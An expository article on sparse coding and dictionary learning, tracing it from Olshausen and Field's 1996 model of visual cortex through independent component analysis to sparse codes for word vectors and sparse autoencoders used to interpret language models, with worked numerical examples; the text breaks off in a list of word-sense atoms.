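# Sparse coding and the dictionary learning used to interpret neural networks

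## The sparse linear model and its terms

Sparse coding describes each data point as a weighted sum of a few elements from a large set. For instance, a small patch of a photograph becomes a weighted sum of simple patterns such as edges, and nearly all the weights for any one patch are zero. An algorithm learns the patterns from a large collection of patches by searching for a set that can describe each patch with only a few patterns.

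Statisticians were already selecting small subsets of variables to explain observations in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014). Signal-processing researchers later worked extensively on wavelets, which are predefined patterns, a few of which can approximate a smooth signal. In 1996 Olshausen and Field learned the patterns from natural images instead, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, and the results resembled the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. In 2023 Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the same idea to the internal activations of a small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that computes the few nonzero weights on the patterns in a single pass. Whether the patterns an SAE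 learns are the parts a language model actually uses is an open question, and three decades of results on sparse coding are relevant to it.

### The model

Let a data point x be a list of m numbers. For a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, m is 100. The model is

x ≈ Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₚdₚ

The matrix D is the *dictionary*, and its p columns d₁, …, dₚ are the *atoms*. Each atom is a list of m numbers, like a data point, so researchers can print the atoms of an image dictionary as small pictures. The vector z is the *code* of x, and each entry zⱼ is a coefficient that gives the amount of atom dⱼ in x. All data points share one dictionary, but each has its own code. The *support* of a code is the set of atoms whose coefficients are not zero, and a code is sparse when its support contains only a small fraction of the p atoms.

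Neuroscientists use the term "basis function" where engineers use "atom", and papers on sparse autoencoders use "feature" or "latent". "Feature" is ambiguous because it can also mean whatever the network itself represents, and researchers disagree about whether the atoms match those things.

Two numbers measure how sparse a code is. *L0* is the number of non-zero coefficients, which is the size of the support. *L1* is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The code (3, 0, −1, 0) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 4. Doubling every coefficient doubles L1 but leaves L0 unchanged.

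Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, give as typical sizes image patches of 100 pixels, a training set of at least 100,000 patches, and a dictionary of 200 atoms, of which any one patch uses perhaps ten. Such a dictionary is *overcomplete*: it has more atoms than the data has dimensions. If the data has m dimensions and the dictionary has exactly m atoms, none of them a combination of the others, every x has one exact code. Adding another atom gives each x infinitely many exact codes, because the new atom is a combination of the old ones and can replace them in any proportion. Sparsity is the rule for choosing among these codes. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, instead compare the number of code elements with the *effective* dimensionality of the input. By that measure, three atoms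 are overcomplete for data that lie on a plane, even if the plane sits in a space of 100 dimensions.

Each data point that an SAE decomposes is an activation, the list of numbers a neural network computes at one layer for one input. Researchers decompose activations because the individual entries, called neurons, seldom have a single meaning. For example, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

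*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) models activations as a ≈ Dz + b, which is the classical template with different data and an added constant vector b. The dictionary has many more atoms than the layer has dimensions, consistent with superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic's announcement of the work by Bricken and colleagues, reports more than 4000 atoms for a layer of 512 neurons, or roughly eight per dimension.

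### A point in the plane and three atoms

A case small enough to work by hand has two dimensions and three atoms, each of length 1:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

The data point is x = (1.2, 1.6). Let t be the amount of d₃ in the code. That amount supplies (0.6t, 0.8t), and d₁ and d₂ have to supply the rest, so every exact code has the form

z = (1.2 − 0.6t, 1.6 − 0.8t, t)

Three values of t are worth setting side by side.

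| t | Code | Atoms in use | L0 | L1 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.2, 1.6, 0) | d₁, d₂ | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 1) | d₁, d₂, d₃ | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 2) | d₃ | 1 | 2.0 | 4 |

When a problem has many solutions, a common choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Here that sum is (2 − t)² + t², which is smallest at t = 1, where the code uses every atom in the dictionary. Squaring penalizes large coefficients disproportionately, so this method favors codes that spread their weight across several atoms.

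L1, by contrast, falls steadily from 2.8 to 2.0 between t = 0 and t = 2, because each unit of d₃ adds 1 to L1 and removes 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 from the other two coefficients. Past t = 2, the coefficients of d₁ and d₂ become negative and their absolute values grow, so L1 rises. The minimum is therefore at t = 2, where only d₃ has a nonzero coefficient. This code also has the smallest L0. In general, the code with the smallest L1 does not always have the smallest L0, and the conditions under which a sparse code is unique depend on how much the atoms overlap.

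All the codes in the table reproduce x exactly, so a perfect reconstruction is not evidence for one support over another. In their monograph, Mairal and colleagues distinguish three aims in analyzing sparse codes: recovering the support, estimating the coefficients, and reproducing the signal. Recovering the support is usually the hardest and reproducing the signal the easiest. Accurate coefficients guarantee a good reconstruction, but inaccurate ones can also produce one.

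The choice of d₃ also rests on an assumption about where x came from. Even if x was actually produced by 1.2 units of d₁ plus 1.6 units of d₂, which the geometry allows, minimising L1 would still return d₃. Olshausen and Field made a corresponding assumption, that natural images have sparse structure, and called it a conjecture.

### The objective, and why atoms have a fixed length

Real data points rarely have an exact code with few non-zero entries, and the dictionary is unknown as well. Sparse coding handles both difficulties with one objective. Write x⁽ⁱ⁾ for the i-th data point and z⁽ⁱ⁾ for its code. The task is to choose D and all the codes so as to minimise

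Σᵢ ( ‖x⁽ⁱ⁾ − Dz⁽ⁱ⁾‖² + λ S(z⁽ⁱ⁾) ), with ‖dⱼ‖ = 1 for every atom

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the squared length of what remains when Dz⁽ⁱ⁾ is subtracted from the data point. S is a sparsity cost, and the positive number λ sets how much error is worth accepting for a sparser code. (Many authors put a factor of ½ before the error, which only changes the scale of λ.)

Olshausen and Field tried three choices for S, summing −exp(−z²), log(1 + z²) or |z| over the coefficients z of the code, and reported qualitatively similar results. Summing |z| gives the L1 norm. They reasoned that among codes of equal variance, such functions favour those with the fewest non-zero coefficients. In the table, for example, the codes at t = 0 and t = 2 have the same sum of squares, and all three functions give a lower total for t = 2 (1.61 against 2.16 for the logarithm).

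L0 would be the most literal choice of S, but finding the best code under it is NP-hard for a general dictionary, and no known method does much better in the worst case than searching through the possible supports. With 200 atoms and a support of ten, there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ supports. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a reason specific to neural networks: the derivative of L0 is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent gets no signal from it. L1 avoids both problems, but it controls the number of non-zero coefficients only indirectly. Mairal and colleagues point out in the 2009 paper that no formula gives this number for a chosen λ. Anyone who wants about ten non-zero coefficients has to find the right λ by trial, or drop the penalty and limit their number directly.

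The objective fails without the condition on the length of the atoms. Multiplying every atom by 10 and dividing every coefficient by 10 leaves the product Dz and the reconstruction error unchanged, but reduces L1 to a tenth. In the example, an atom of length 10 in the direction of d₃ needs a coefficient of 0.2 instead of 2, and an atom of length 1,000 needs 0.002. Without the condition, the atoms grow without limit, the coefficients shrink towards zero, and the penalty vanishes for dense codes as much as for sparse ones. L0 would not have this problem, since dividing a nonzero coefficient by 10 does not make it zero.

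Unequal lengths cause a subtler problem, because they can change which code has the smallest L1 norm. If d₁ and d₂ have length 10 while d₃ keeps length 1, the two-atom code has an L1 norm of 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.28, and the code with d₃ alone still has an L1 norm of 2.0. The L1 minimum is now the less sparse code, although the three directions haven't changed. If all atoms have the same length, the L1 norm penalizes every direction equally.

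Methods differ in how they enforce the condition. In 1996 Olshausen and Field rescaled each basis function during training so that all coefficients kept equal variance. Mairal and colleagues require a length of at most 1. For any atom in use, this is equivalent to requiring exactly 1, because lengthening a shorter atom lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. SAE training usually holds the length at 1. Barez and colleagues explain that otherwise many coefficients would stay active at small values and the atoms would lengthen to compensate, which would lower the loss without increasing sparsity.

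### Inference, learning and encoding

Minimising the objective involves two problems that are easy to run together, and an SAE adds another.

*Sparse inference* is the problem of finding the code z of a data point x when the dictionary is already known, as in the three-atom example. With L1 as the sparsity cost, the problem is convex, so a code that no small change can improve is optimal. Iterative algorithms can approximate an optimal code to any desired accuracy, but they must be run again for each data point.

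*Dictionary learning* is the problem of finding D from many data points whose codes are unknown. Most algorithms alternate between fixing D to infer the codes and fixing the codes to adjust D so that the reconstruction error falls. The first step is sparse inference, which Mairal and colleagues note takes most of the computing time. Each step is a convex problem but the joint problem is not, so a run can settle on a dictionary that is not the best one. Even the best dictionary is not unique, because reordering the atoms, or flipping the sign of an atom together with its coefficients, leaves the objective unchanged. A dictionary of p atoms therefore has p! × 2ᵖ equivalent versions, or 48 for three atoms.

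*Training an encoder* replaces the separate optimisation for each data point with a function that maps any x to a code. Before the work on language models, *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) divided sparse feature learning into an algorithm that produces the dictionary and one that uses it to encode new inputs. When the encoder is a trained network, the approach is usually called *amortised inference*, because the optimisation is done once, in training, and each later code takes a single pass through the network. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this approach particularly attractive when the dataset is large and the dictionary highly overcomplete. Both conditions hold for language models, and Barez and colleagues judge that solving for each activation separately does not scale to them.

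### The one-layer sparse autoencoder

The basic SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz + b′

W is a matrix with one row per atom, b holds one number per atom, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary D and adds a constant vector b′. Training adjusts W, b, D and b′ together by gradient descent on the objective above, using the encoder's output in place of the freely chosen codes.

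Suppose the encoder uses the same three atoms as the rows of W, with b′ = 0. For x = (1.2, 1.6), the product Wx is (1.2, 1.6, 2.0). All three entries are positive because all three atoms overlap with x, so with b = 0 the reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), which is twice too large. Setting b = (−1.2, −1.6, 0) removes d₁ and d₂, and the encoder returns (0, 0, 2), which has the smallest L1 norm of the codes that reconstruct x exactly. However, the same weights and biases work badly for the point (1.2, 0), which is 1.2 units of d₁. The encoder returns (0, 0, 0.72), which uses the wrong atom and gives a poor reconstruction. Training would find better weights than these hand-picked ones, but the encoder would still have to use one set for all the data.

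*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as sparse coding under the constraint that each code must be one the encoder can produce. For a given dictionary, the encoder's code can therefore do no better than the code found by fully optimising the same objective. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, call the shortfall the amortisation gap.

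ReLU adds a further restriction because its output is never negative. Classical sparse coding represents the point (−1.2, −1.6) as −2 units of d₃, but an SAE of this form needs a separate atom, (−0.6, −0.8), for the opposite direction. Without negative coefficients, there is also no freedom to flip signs.

When an SAE gives a misleading code, the dictionary or the encoder may be at fault. O'Neill and colleagues separate these two sources of error on synthetic data, where the true atoms and codes are known. In one setting they train encoders directly on the true codes, in another they supply the true dictionary so that only inference remains, and in a third they supply neither. In a real network the true codes are unknown, but one can still partly separate the two by keeping a trained SAE's decoder, discarding its encoder, and solving the sparse inference problem for each activation from scratch.

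## Natural images and the visual cortex: Olshausen and Field, 1996

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Many of its neurons are *simple cells*, each of which responds to light in one small region of the visual field, the cell's receptive field. Light excites the cell in some parts of that region and inhibits it in others. These parts are long, narrow and parallel, so the cell responds most to an edge or bar with a particular position, angle and rough width. Physiologists call such receptive fields localised, oriented and *bandpass*. A bandpass cell responds only to a limited range of spatial frequencies (light–dark cycles per unit of distance), usually one to two octaves wide, where an octave is a doubling of frequency.

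Hubel and Wiesel had described these cells in monkeys by 1968, but their description did not explain why the cortex has them. In 1992, Barlow and Tolhurst asked, "Why do we have edge detectors?" (quoted in Bell and Sejnowski, 1997, *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*). Several groups had trained learning algorithms on natural images, hoping to obtain similar receptive fields, but according to Olshausen and Field, none had produced a full set with all three properties. In 1996, they tested whether requiring sparse codes would be enough to produce one.

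### From redundancy to sparseness

In *Things we think we know, and things we should know*, Olshausen credits Attneave in 1954 and Barlow in 1961 with the efficient coding hypothesis, the idea that nervous systems should exploit the statistical dependencies in sensory signals. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a code with one neuron per pixel would be highly redundant. Barlow proposed that the cortex reduces this redundancy, ideally until the activities of its feature detectors are statistically independent. On his account, an edge is a suspicious coincidence because many pixels change together along a line, and one detector can represent the whole edge.

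Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a variable is, connects independence with sparseness. The entropies of the individual coefficients add up to at least their joint entropy, and the two are equal only when the coefficients are independent. If a code preserves the information in the image, its joint entropy is fixed, so lowering the individual entropies brings the coefficients closer to independence. A coefficient that is nearly always close to zero and occasionally large has low entropy, whereas a Gaussian has the highest entropy possible for its variance. Sparse codes are therefore one kind of low-entropy code, and Olshausen and Field chose that kind because they conjectured that natural images have sparse structure.

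The conjecture drew on Field's 1987 and 1994 papers, which related the statistics of natural images to the responses of cortical cells. Field argued that each detector should be active as rarely as possible. Earlier work had shown that wavelet codes, whose elements resemble simple-cell receptive fields, represent natural images sparsely. It was still unknown whether a search for sparseness that starts from random patterns would arrive at such elements.

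Földiák had built a network in 1990 that learned sparse codes by simple rules. The rules made each unit active only a small fraction of the time and used inhibition between units to keep their activities uncorrelated. However, Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) note in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* that Földiák did not show that his rules produce the variety of receptive fields in V1.

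Olshausen also gives a practical argument for sparse codes. If each neuron stands for one thing, N neurons can represent only N things. If any combination of neurons may be active, they can represent 2ᴺ things, but other neurons would have difficulty reading the code. If K neurons are active at a time, the code can represent on the order of Nᴷ things and remains easy to read. With 100 neurons and five active at a time, there are about 75 million combinations.

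### Why principal components fail

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds orthogonal directions that capture as much of the variance in the data as possible and whose coefficients are uncorrelated. Olshausen and Field computed all 64 principal components of 8 × 8 patches from natural scenes. The components extend across the whole patch, and the great majority resemble no known cortical receptive field. The first few look oriented, but edges are not the cause, because images with the same amplitude spectrum as natural scenes but randomised phases, which contain no edges, give components that look identical.

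The amplitude spectrum records how much of each spatial frequency an image contains, and the phases record how the waves at those frequencies line up. A sharp edge appears where waves of many frequencies line up at the same place. PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. These depend only on the amplitudes, so PCA cannot detect the alignment.

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, showed the limit of pairwise statistics with a picture of squiggly lines. They measured the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels within a radius of 8 pixels and synthesised a new image with the same statistics, but it did not contain the lines. An image synthesised from the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks did contain them, even though each block spans a much smaller distance, because those statistics covered nine pixels at once.

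Decorrelation also does not determine a unique code. Bell and Sejnowski describe a family of linear transformations whose outputs are uncorrelated. It includes PCA, whose filters cover the entire patch, and zero-phase whitening (ZCA), whose filters are centred on single pixels. Neither yields oriented edges, and choosing among such codes requires another criterion.

### The algorithm

Olshausen and Field minimised the sparse coding objective in two nested loops. The inner loop performs sparse inference on one patch. Each coefficient follows the equation

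dzⱼ/dt = bⱼ − Σₖ Cⱼₖzₖ − (λ/σ) S′(zⱼ/σ)

until it settles, where σ is a constant that sets the scale of the coefficients and S′ is the slope of the sparsity cost. The number bⱼ = dⱼ·x measures how well atom j matches the patch, and Cⱼₖ = dⱼ·dₖ is the overlap between atoms j and k. The first term excites a unit in proportion to its match. The sum subtracts what the active atoms already account for, and the last term pushes the coefficient towards zero.

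In the earlier example with three atoms in the plane, the point (1.2, 1.6) has matches of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 with the atoms. The third atom overlaps the other two by 0.6 and 0.8, so when its coefficient is 2, it subtracts 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from their inputs, leaving both at zero. Every exact code produces the same cancellation, so the network moves towards this one because of the sparsity term. The encoder of an SAE starts from similar matches, but its units have fixed biases instead of this competition.

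All three sparsity costs, −exp(−z²), log(1 + z²) and |z|, penalize small coefficients more steeply than large ones, relative to their size. For the logarithm, the slope divided by the coefficient is 2/(1 + z²), which is 1.98 at z = 0.1 and 0.08 at z = 5. Weak coefficients therefore shrink proportionally more than strong ones. Only |z| has a corner at zero, which makes some coefficients exactly zero; the other two costs only make weak coefficients small. The main experiment used the logarithm, so counting non-zero coefficients would be uninformative, and Olshausen and Field instead measured sparseness by the shape of the coefficient distribution.

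The outer loop adjusts the atoms. After every 100 patches, each atom changes by

Δdⱼ = η ⟨(x − Dz) zⱼ⟩

where η is the learning rate and the angle brackets denote an average over patches. An atom moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed in the patches where its coefficient was large. Because the inner loop has just suppressed the small coefficients, part of what it missed is what those coefficients would have supplied. Over many updates the atoms become ones that can do without them, with as little reconstruction error as possible. Later methods such as K-SVD replace this gradient step with more direct updates.

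The algorithm also has to rescale the atoms during training to stop them from growing without limit. In *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, Olshausen (1996) called this normalisation rather ad hoc. He showed that if the algorithm kept a spread of plausible values for each coefficient, with variance vⱼ, rather than one best value, the objective would include the term Σⱼ vⱼ‖dⱼ‖², which would limit the atoms' growth without a separate rule.

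Olshausen and Field also filtered the images before training. In natural images, amplitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to spatial frequency, so squared error on raw pixels mostly measures error in the broad light and dark regions. *Whitening* levels the spectrum by multiplying each component by its frequency f, which removes most of the pairwise correlation between pixels. The full filter was

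R(f) = f exp(−(f/f₀)⁴), with f₀ = 200 cycles per picture

The exponential factor suppresses the highest frequencies, where the rectangular pixel grid creates artefacts.

Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland report in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* that a 16 × 16 patch, which has 256 pixels, has only about 100 independent dimensions after this kind of filtering. A dictionary of 192 atoms is therefore about twofold overcomplete, even though it has fewer atoms than the patch has pixels.

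### What the training produced

In the main experiment, Olshausen and Field trained a dictionary of 192 randomly initialized atoms on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. The dictionary stabilized after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

The vast majority of the atoms were localised and oriented, and different atoms were selective for different scales. The low-frequency atoms were not localised and covered larger areas. Together the atoms spanned position, orientation and scale much as a wavelet code does. Their bandwidth averaged 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and their length-to-width ratio averaged 1.3, compared with about 2. Both measures had a standard deviation of 0.5. Olshausen and Field judged the match reasonable, although the atoms were typically less elongated than the receptive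 fields of simple cells.

Olshausen and Field measured sparseness by kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and grows as a distribution becomes more peaked with heavier tails. The kurtosis of the coefficients was 7 with the random starting atoms and 20 after training, under the same penalty. Entropy fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, and the reconstruction error after training was 10% of the image variance. Because the inner loop makes codes fairly sparse even with a random dictionary, the gain over random atoms is better evidence that the learned atoms match something in the data than sparseness alone.

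An atom is the pattern a coefficient adds to the reconstruction, while a receptive field is the pattern of light a unit responds to. To compare their model with cells, Olshausen and Field therefore measured each unit's receptive field by presenting single spots at every position and recording the unit's response. The receptive fields had much the same form as the atoms but were somewhat smaller, because competition makes each unit more selective. The decoder columns and encoder rows of an SAE differ in a similar way.

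To check that the algorithm could find sparse structure, Olshausen and Field ran it on three sets of artificial images with known components. In the first, each pixel had an independent random intensity, usually small. The second combined gratings whose intensities were chosen in the same way, and the third combined overlapping *Gabor functions*, which are waves that fade out with distance from a centre. Starting from random atoms, the algorithm recovered the components of all three sets.

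The first two sets also show that the algorithm does not produce localised edges from every input. The tests are less informative about photographs, because the artificial images satisfied the model's assumptions, which photographs satisfy only approximately. For example, the model adds the contributions of two objects together, but in a photograph a nearer object hides what is behind it.

### The penalty as a prior

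Harpur and Prager, who independently developed a virtually identical algorithm, pointed out that the objective has a probabilistic interpretation. Suppose that each coefficient comes independently from a distribution with density proportional to exp(−βS(z)), and that the patch is the resulting sum of atoms plus Gaussian noise of variance ν. As Olshausen derived, the negative logarithm of the joint probability of the patch and its code is then

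(1/2ν) ( ‖x − Dz‖² + 2νβ Σⱼ S(zⱼ) ) + constant

The large bracket is the sparse coding objective with λ = 2νβ, so minimising it over z gives the most probable code. The sparsity cost is, up to scale, the negative logarithm of a prior, which is the distribution assumed for the coefficients before seeing the patch.

With S(z) = |z|, the prior is proportional to exp(−β|z|), which is the Laplace distribution, so an L1 penalty is equivalent to assuming Laplace-distributed coefficients. Basis pursuit, a signal-processing method for fixed dictionaries, uses the same penalty. S(z) = log(1 + z²) corresponds to a Cauchy distribution when β = 1, and S(z) = −exp(−z²) to a sparse distribution with no standard name. S(z) = z² would correspond to a Gaussian. Values more than four standard deviations from zero occur about 35 times in 10,000 draws from a Laplace distribution, and less than once from a Gaussian.

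A coefficient drawn from a Laplace distribution is almost never exactly zero, but an L1 code contains exact zeros because the method returns the single most probable code. The prior treats the atoms as independent, so the presence of one doesn't change the probability that another is present. Olshausen wrote that a linear code may not achieve independence for natural images, and suggested priors that include dependencies between coefficients.

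Learning the dictionary D involves another approximation. Full maximum likelihood would average over all the codes that could have produced each patch, which is computationally intractable, so the 1996 algorithm uses only the best code for each one. Olshausen considered this reasonable when the noise is small and the distributions are smooth with a single peak. He warned that using the same shortcut to learn the scale β of each prior could favour flat priors, which allow perfect reconstruction because they penalise nothing.

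### More atoms than dimensions

Olshausen and Field (1997) explain how overcompleteness affects neurons' responses. When atoms are not linearly independent, the sparsity penalty selects only those needed to represent a given image, so a unit's response is no longer a linear function of the image.

The three atoms in the plane illustrate the effect. The exact code with the smallest L1 norm gives d₁ a coefficient of 1.2 for the input (1.2, 0) and zero for (0, 1.6). A linear unit with these responses would respond to the sum of the two inputs, (1.2, 1.6), with 1.2. But the exact code with the smallest L1 norm for that sum uses only d₃, so the coefficient of d₁ is zero. Olshausen and Field proposed that such interactions could explain the weak non-linearities in simple cells, and derived predictions about how units should interact when the input is natural.

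In 2009 Olshausen and colleagues went beyond twofold overcompleteness. Their baseline dictionary had 100 Gabor-like atoms with bandwidths clustered around 1.5 octaves, and an average patch used 20 of them. They also trained dictionaries 2.5, 5 and 10 times overcomplete, each at three levels of sparsity. As the dictionary grew or the codes became sparser, the single cluster split into three families: elongated ridges, round blobs of several sizes, and gratings. All the dictionaries were trained on natural images, so the kinds of atom that appear depend on the chosen dictionary size and sparsity as well as on the data.

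### Independent component analysis

Bell and Sejnowski obtained edge filters by optimising directly for independence, Barlow's criterion. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which in its basic form assumes as many atoms as dimensions and no noise. Each patch x = Dz then has exactly one code, z = Wx with W = D⁻¹, and the goal is to learn the W that makes the outputs as independent as possible. Their algorithm passes each output through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, and maximises the joint entropy of the results. They trained it on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four scenes with trees and leaves. The learned filters were localised and oriented, and their outputs were sparser than those of PCA or ZCA filters.

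Bell and Sejnowski's objective has no explicit sparsity term, but the sigmoid plays a similar role. Olshausen showed that the algorithm solves the same maximum-likelihood problem as sparse coding, with the slope of the sigmoid as the prior density. For the logistic function they used, this density is more peaked than a Gaussian. Both methods therefore favour sparse coefficients, so Bell and Sejnowski's result is not fully independent support for the link between natural images and edges.

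ICA computes the code with a single matrix multiplication, so it needs no inner loop, and it does not have to approximate the average over codes. But as Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) note, it cannot model noise separately from the signal or use more atoms than dimensions. Lewicki and Sejnowski's *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding* generalised ICA to overcomplete dictionaries with a Laplace prior, which made the code a non-linear function of the data again. An SAE also computes the code in a single pass, but it uses an overcomplete dictionary, for which no matrix W can recover every code.

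### Whether V1 uses a sparse code

Neuroscientists use "sparse" in two senses. *Population sparseness* means that few neurons are active at any given time, and *lifetime sparseness* means that each neuron responds to few stimuli. Olshausen lists eight groups of recordings as evidence for sparse coding. One is from the visual cortex of macaques, another is from a higher visual area in humans, and the rest are from other systems, including an insect's mushroom body, the zebra finch's song system and the rat's whisker cortex. The list supports sparse coding as a general strategy of nervous systems more than it supports the specific claim about V1.

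Zylberberg and colleagues point out that other recordings show dense activity, or a mixture of dense and sparse, and that there is no obvious absolute standard for how sparse cortical activity would have to be. There is better evidence for a relative effect, in which inhibition between neurons makes responses to natural images sparser and less correlated when the stimulus covers more of the visual field. Competition between units in an overcomplete code would have the same effect, but so could other forms of inhibition.

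The 1996 algorithm also failed to reproduce the variety of receptive field shapes in V1, which include small unoriented fields and long edge detectors as well as Gabor-like fields. Rehn and Sommer responded with a model that minimises the number of active neurons, in effect an L0 penalty, instead of their total activity. It learned all three types, and Zylberberg and colleagues describe its match to recorded cells as quantitative. Changing the penalty improved the fit, although a sufficiently overcomplete L1 dictionary shows a similar variety.

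Researchers also disagree about whether a cortex could learn this way. Changes in a synapse can presumably depend only on its own strength and the activity of the two neurons it connects. Olshausen and Field maintained in 1996 that their learning rule can be implemented locally, with the units feeding their outputs back to form a reconstruction and the weights changing according to the remaining error. Zylberberg and colleagues call the rule non-local because that error depends on the activities and weights of every other unit. Bell and Sejnowski call their own ICA rule non-local too.

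Zylberberg and colleagues built SAILnet, a network that uses only local learning rules. It has 1,536 units, six for every pixel of a 16 × 16 patch, which communicate by spikes. Each input connection changes according to the activity at its two ends and its current strength. The inhibitory connections adjust to keep units uncorrelated, and each unit's threshold adjusts to keep its average firing rate at a low target. When activity is very sparse and uncorrelated, units are seldom active at the same time, so the rule for the input connections approximates the non-local one on average.

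After training on natural images, SAILnet had all three types of receptive field. Zylberberg and colleagues fitted Gabor functions to its receptive fields and to those recorded in macaque V1, and the network's shapes covered the range of the recorded ones. However, the fit succeeded for only 116 of the 250 recorded cells, and the shapes may not occur in the same proportions in the network as in V1. The network also alternates between settling on a code and learning, and Zylberberg and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what would make real neurons switch between the two. SAILnet therefore shows that local rules can produce these receptive fields, but not that V1 uses such rules.

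A more general objection is that the resemblance to V1 is only modest evidence for sparse coding in particular if many learning rules yield similar receptive field shapes from the same images. *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* reports simulations in which the variety of these shapes depends mainly on the statistics of the input and only weakly on the neurons' non-linearity.

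A stricter test uses animals reared with abnormal visual input, whose receptive fields develop differently. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) applied three sparse coding models to six such conditions, and the models matched the experimental changes in all six. This is evidence that sparse coding can predict receptive fields that develop under abnormal input as well as normal ones. But the three models did about equally well, so the test does not show which of them is closest to the cortex.

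### Neurons as factors and neurons as data

In the V1 model, the data are the pixels of an image, and each neuron is a sparse factor whose activity is its coefficient. When researchers apply sparse coding to artificial networks, they instead treat the neurons' activities as the data and infer the sparse factors, which are unobserved.

| | Model of V1 | Interpretation of a neural network |
|---|---|---|
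| Data point x | pixels of an image patch | activations of the neurons in a layer |
| Coefficient zⱼ | activity of one neuron | inferred amount of one feature |
| Atom dⱼ | pattern of light | pattern of activity across neurons |

Because of this reversal, researchers lack the comparison that made the 1996 result persuasive. Physiologists had measured receptive fields without using a sparse coding model, so Olshausen and Field could compare their atoms with those measurements. Researchers can read the activity of every neuron in a language model exactly, but they use these readings as the input to dictionary learning and have no separate recordings of the features to compare with the atoms.

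## Language model activations: from word vectors to sparse autoencoders

In the mid-2010s, computational linguists began applying sparse coding to word vectors. A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that an algorithm assigns to a word after processing a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "shoe" lies near "jacket". The individual numbers seldom have a recognisable meaning, but researchers could compare the atoms of a word-vector dictionary with lexicographers' catalogues of word senses and with ordinary readers' judgements of which words belong together.

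### Sparse codes for words

In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) minimised squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the codes. They also added a small penalty on the squared norm of the dictionary, tuned to keep the atoms' lengths close to 1 without a strict constraint.

They applied the method to four sets of word vectors. For the set produced by the GloVe algorithm, they learned 3,000 atoms from 300-dimensional vectors, and 91% of the coefficients were zero. Each word still had about 270 non-zero coefficients, almost as many as the numbers in its original vector. The codes are sparse relative to the size of the dictionary, but each has too many non-zero coefficients to read at a glance.

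The sparse codes averaged 75.2 across the four sets of word vectors and seven language tasks, compared with 71.0 for the original vectors. Six of the tasks used a linear classifier, which benefits from having ten times as many inputs, so the higher score is weak evidence that the atoms are meaningful.

Faruqui and colleagues used a word intrusion test to check more directly whether individual dimensions have meaning. A judge sees the four words that rank highest on one dimension, mixed with an intruder that ranks in the bottom half on that dimension but near the top on another, and has to pick out the intruder. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Three judges averaged 57% accuracy on the original vectors and 71% on the sparse codes, compared with 20% for guessing. The test covered only the dimensions with the highest variance, so the others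 may be less coherent.

### The senses of an ambiguous word

The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, but it has only one vector. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) argued that the vector for a word with several senses is a weighted sum of the vectors those senses would have separately.

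Their argument starts from a simple model of text. At each point the text has a topic, represented by a vector c, and a word with vector v appears with probability proportional to exp(c·v). Under this model, a word's vector is roughly the average of the vectors of its contexts, after a linear transformation that is the same for all words. If one sense accounts for f₁ of the word's occurrences and another for f₂, the average divides in the same proportion:

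v ≈ (f₁ v₁ + f₂ v₂) / (f₁ + f₂)

Arora and colleagues tested this formula on artificial ambiguous words. They chose random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single new token throughout the text, and trained a vector for that token. With ten pairs, the trained GloVe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted ones. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77.

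Any vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways, so the formula doesn't determine the senses of a real word. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making all words share one dictionary. They trained 300-dimensional vectors on a Wikipedia corpus of 3 billion tokens and used the K-SVD algorithm to learn about 2,000 atoms, with at most five per word. In a shared dictionary, the clothing sense of "tie" uses the same atom as words such as "shoe" and "jacket".

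The five atoms for "tie" have these among their nearest words:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, league
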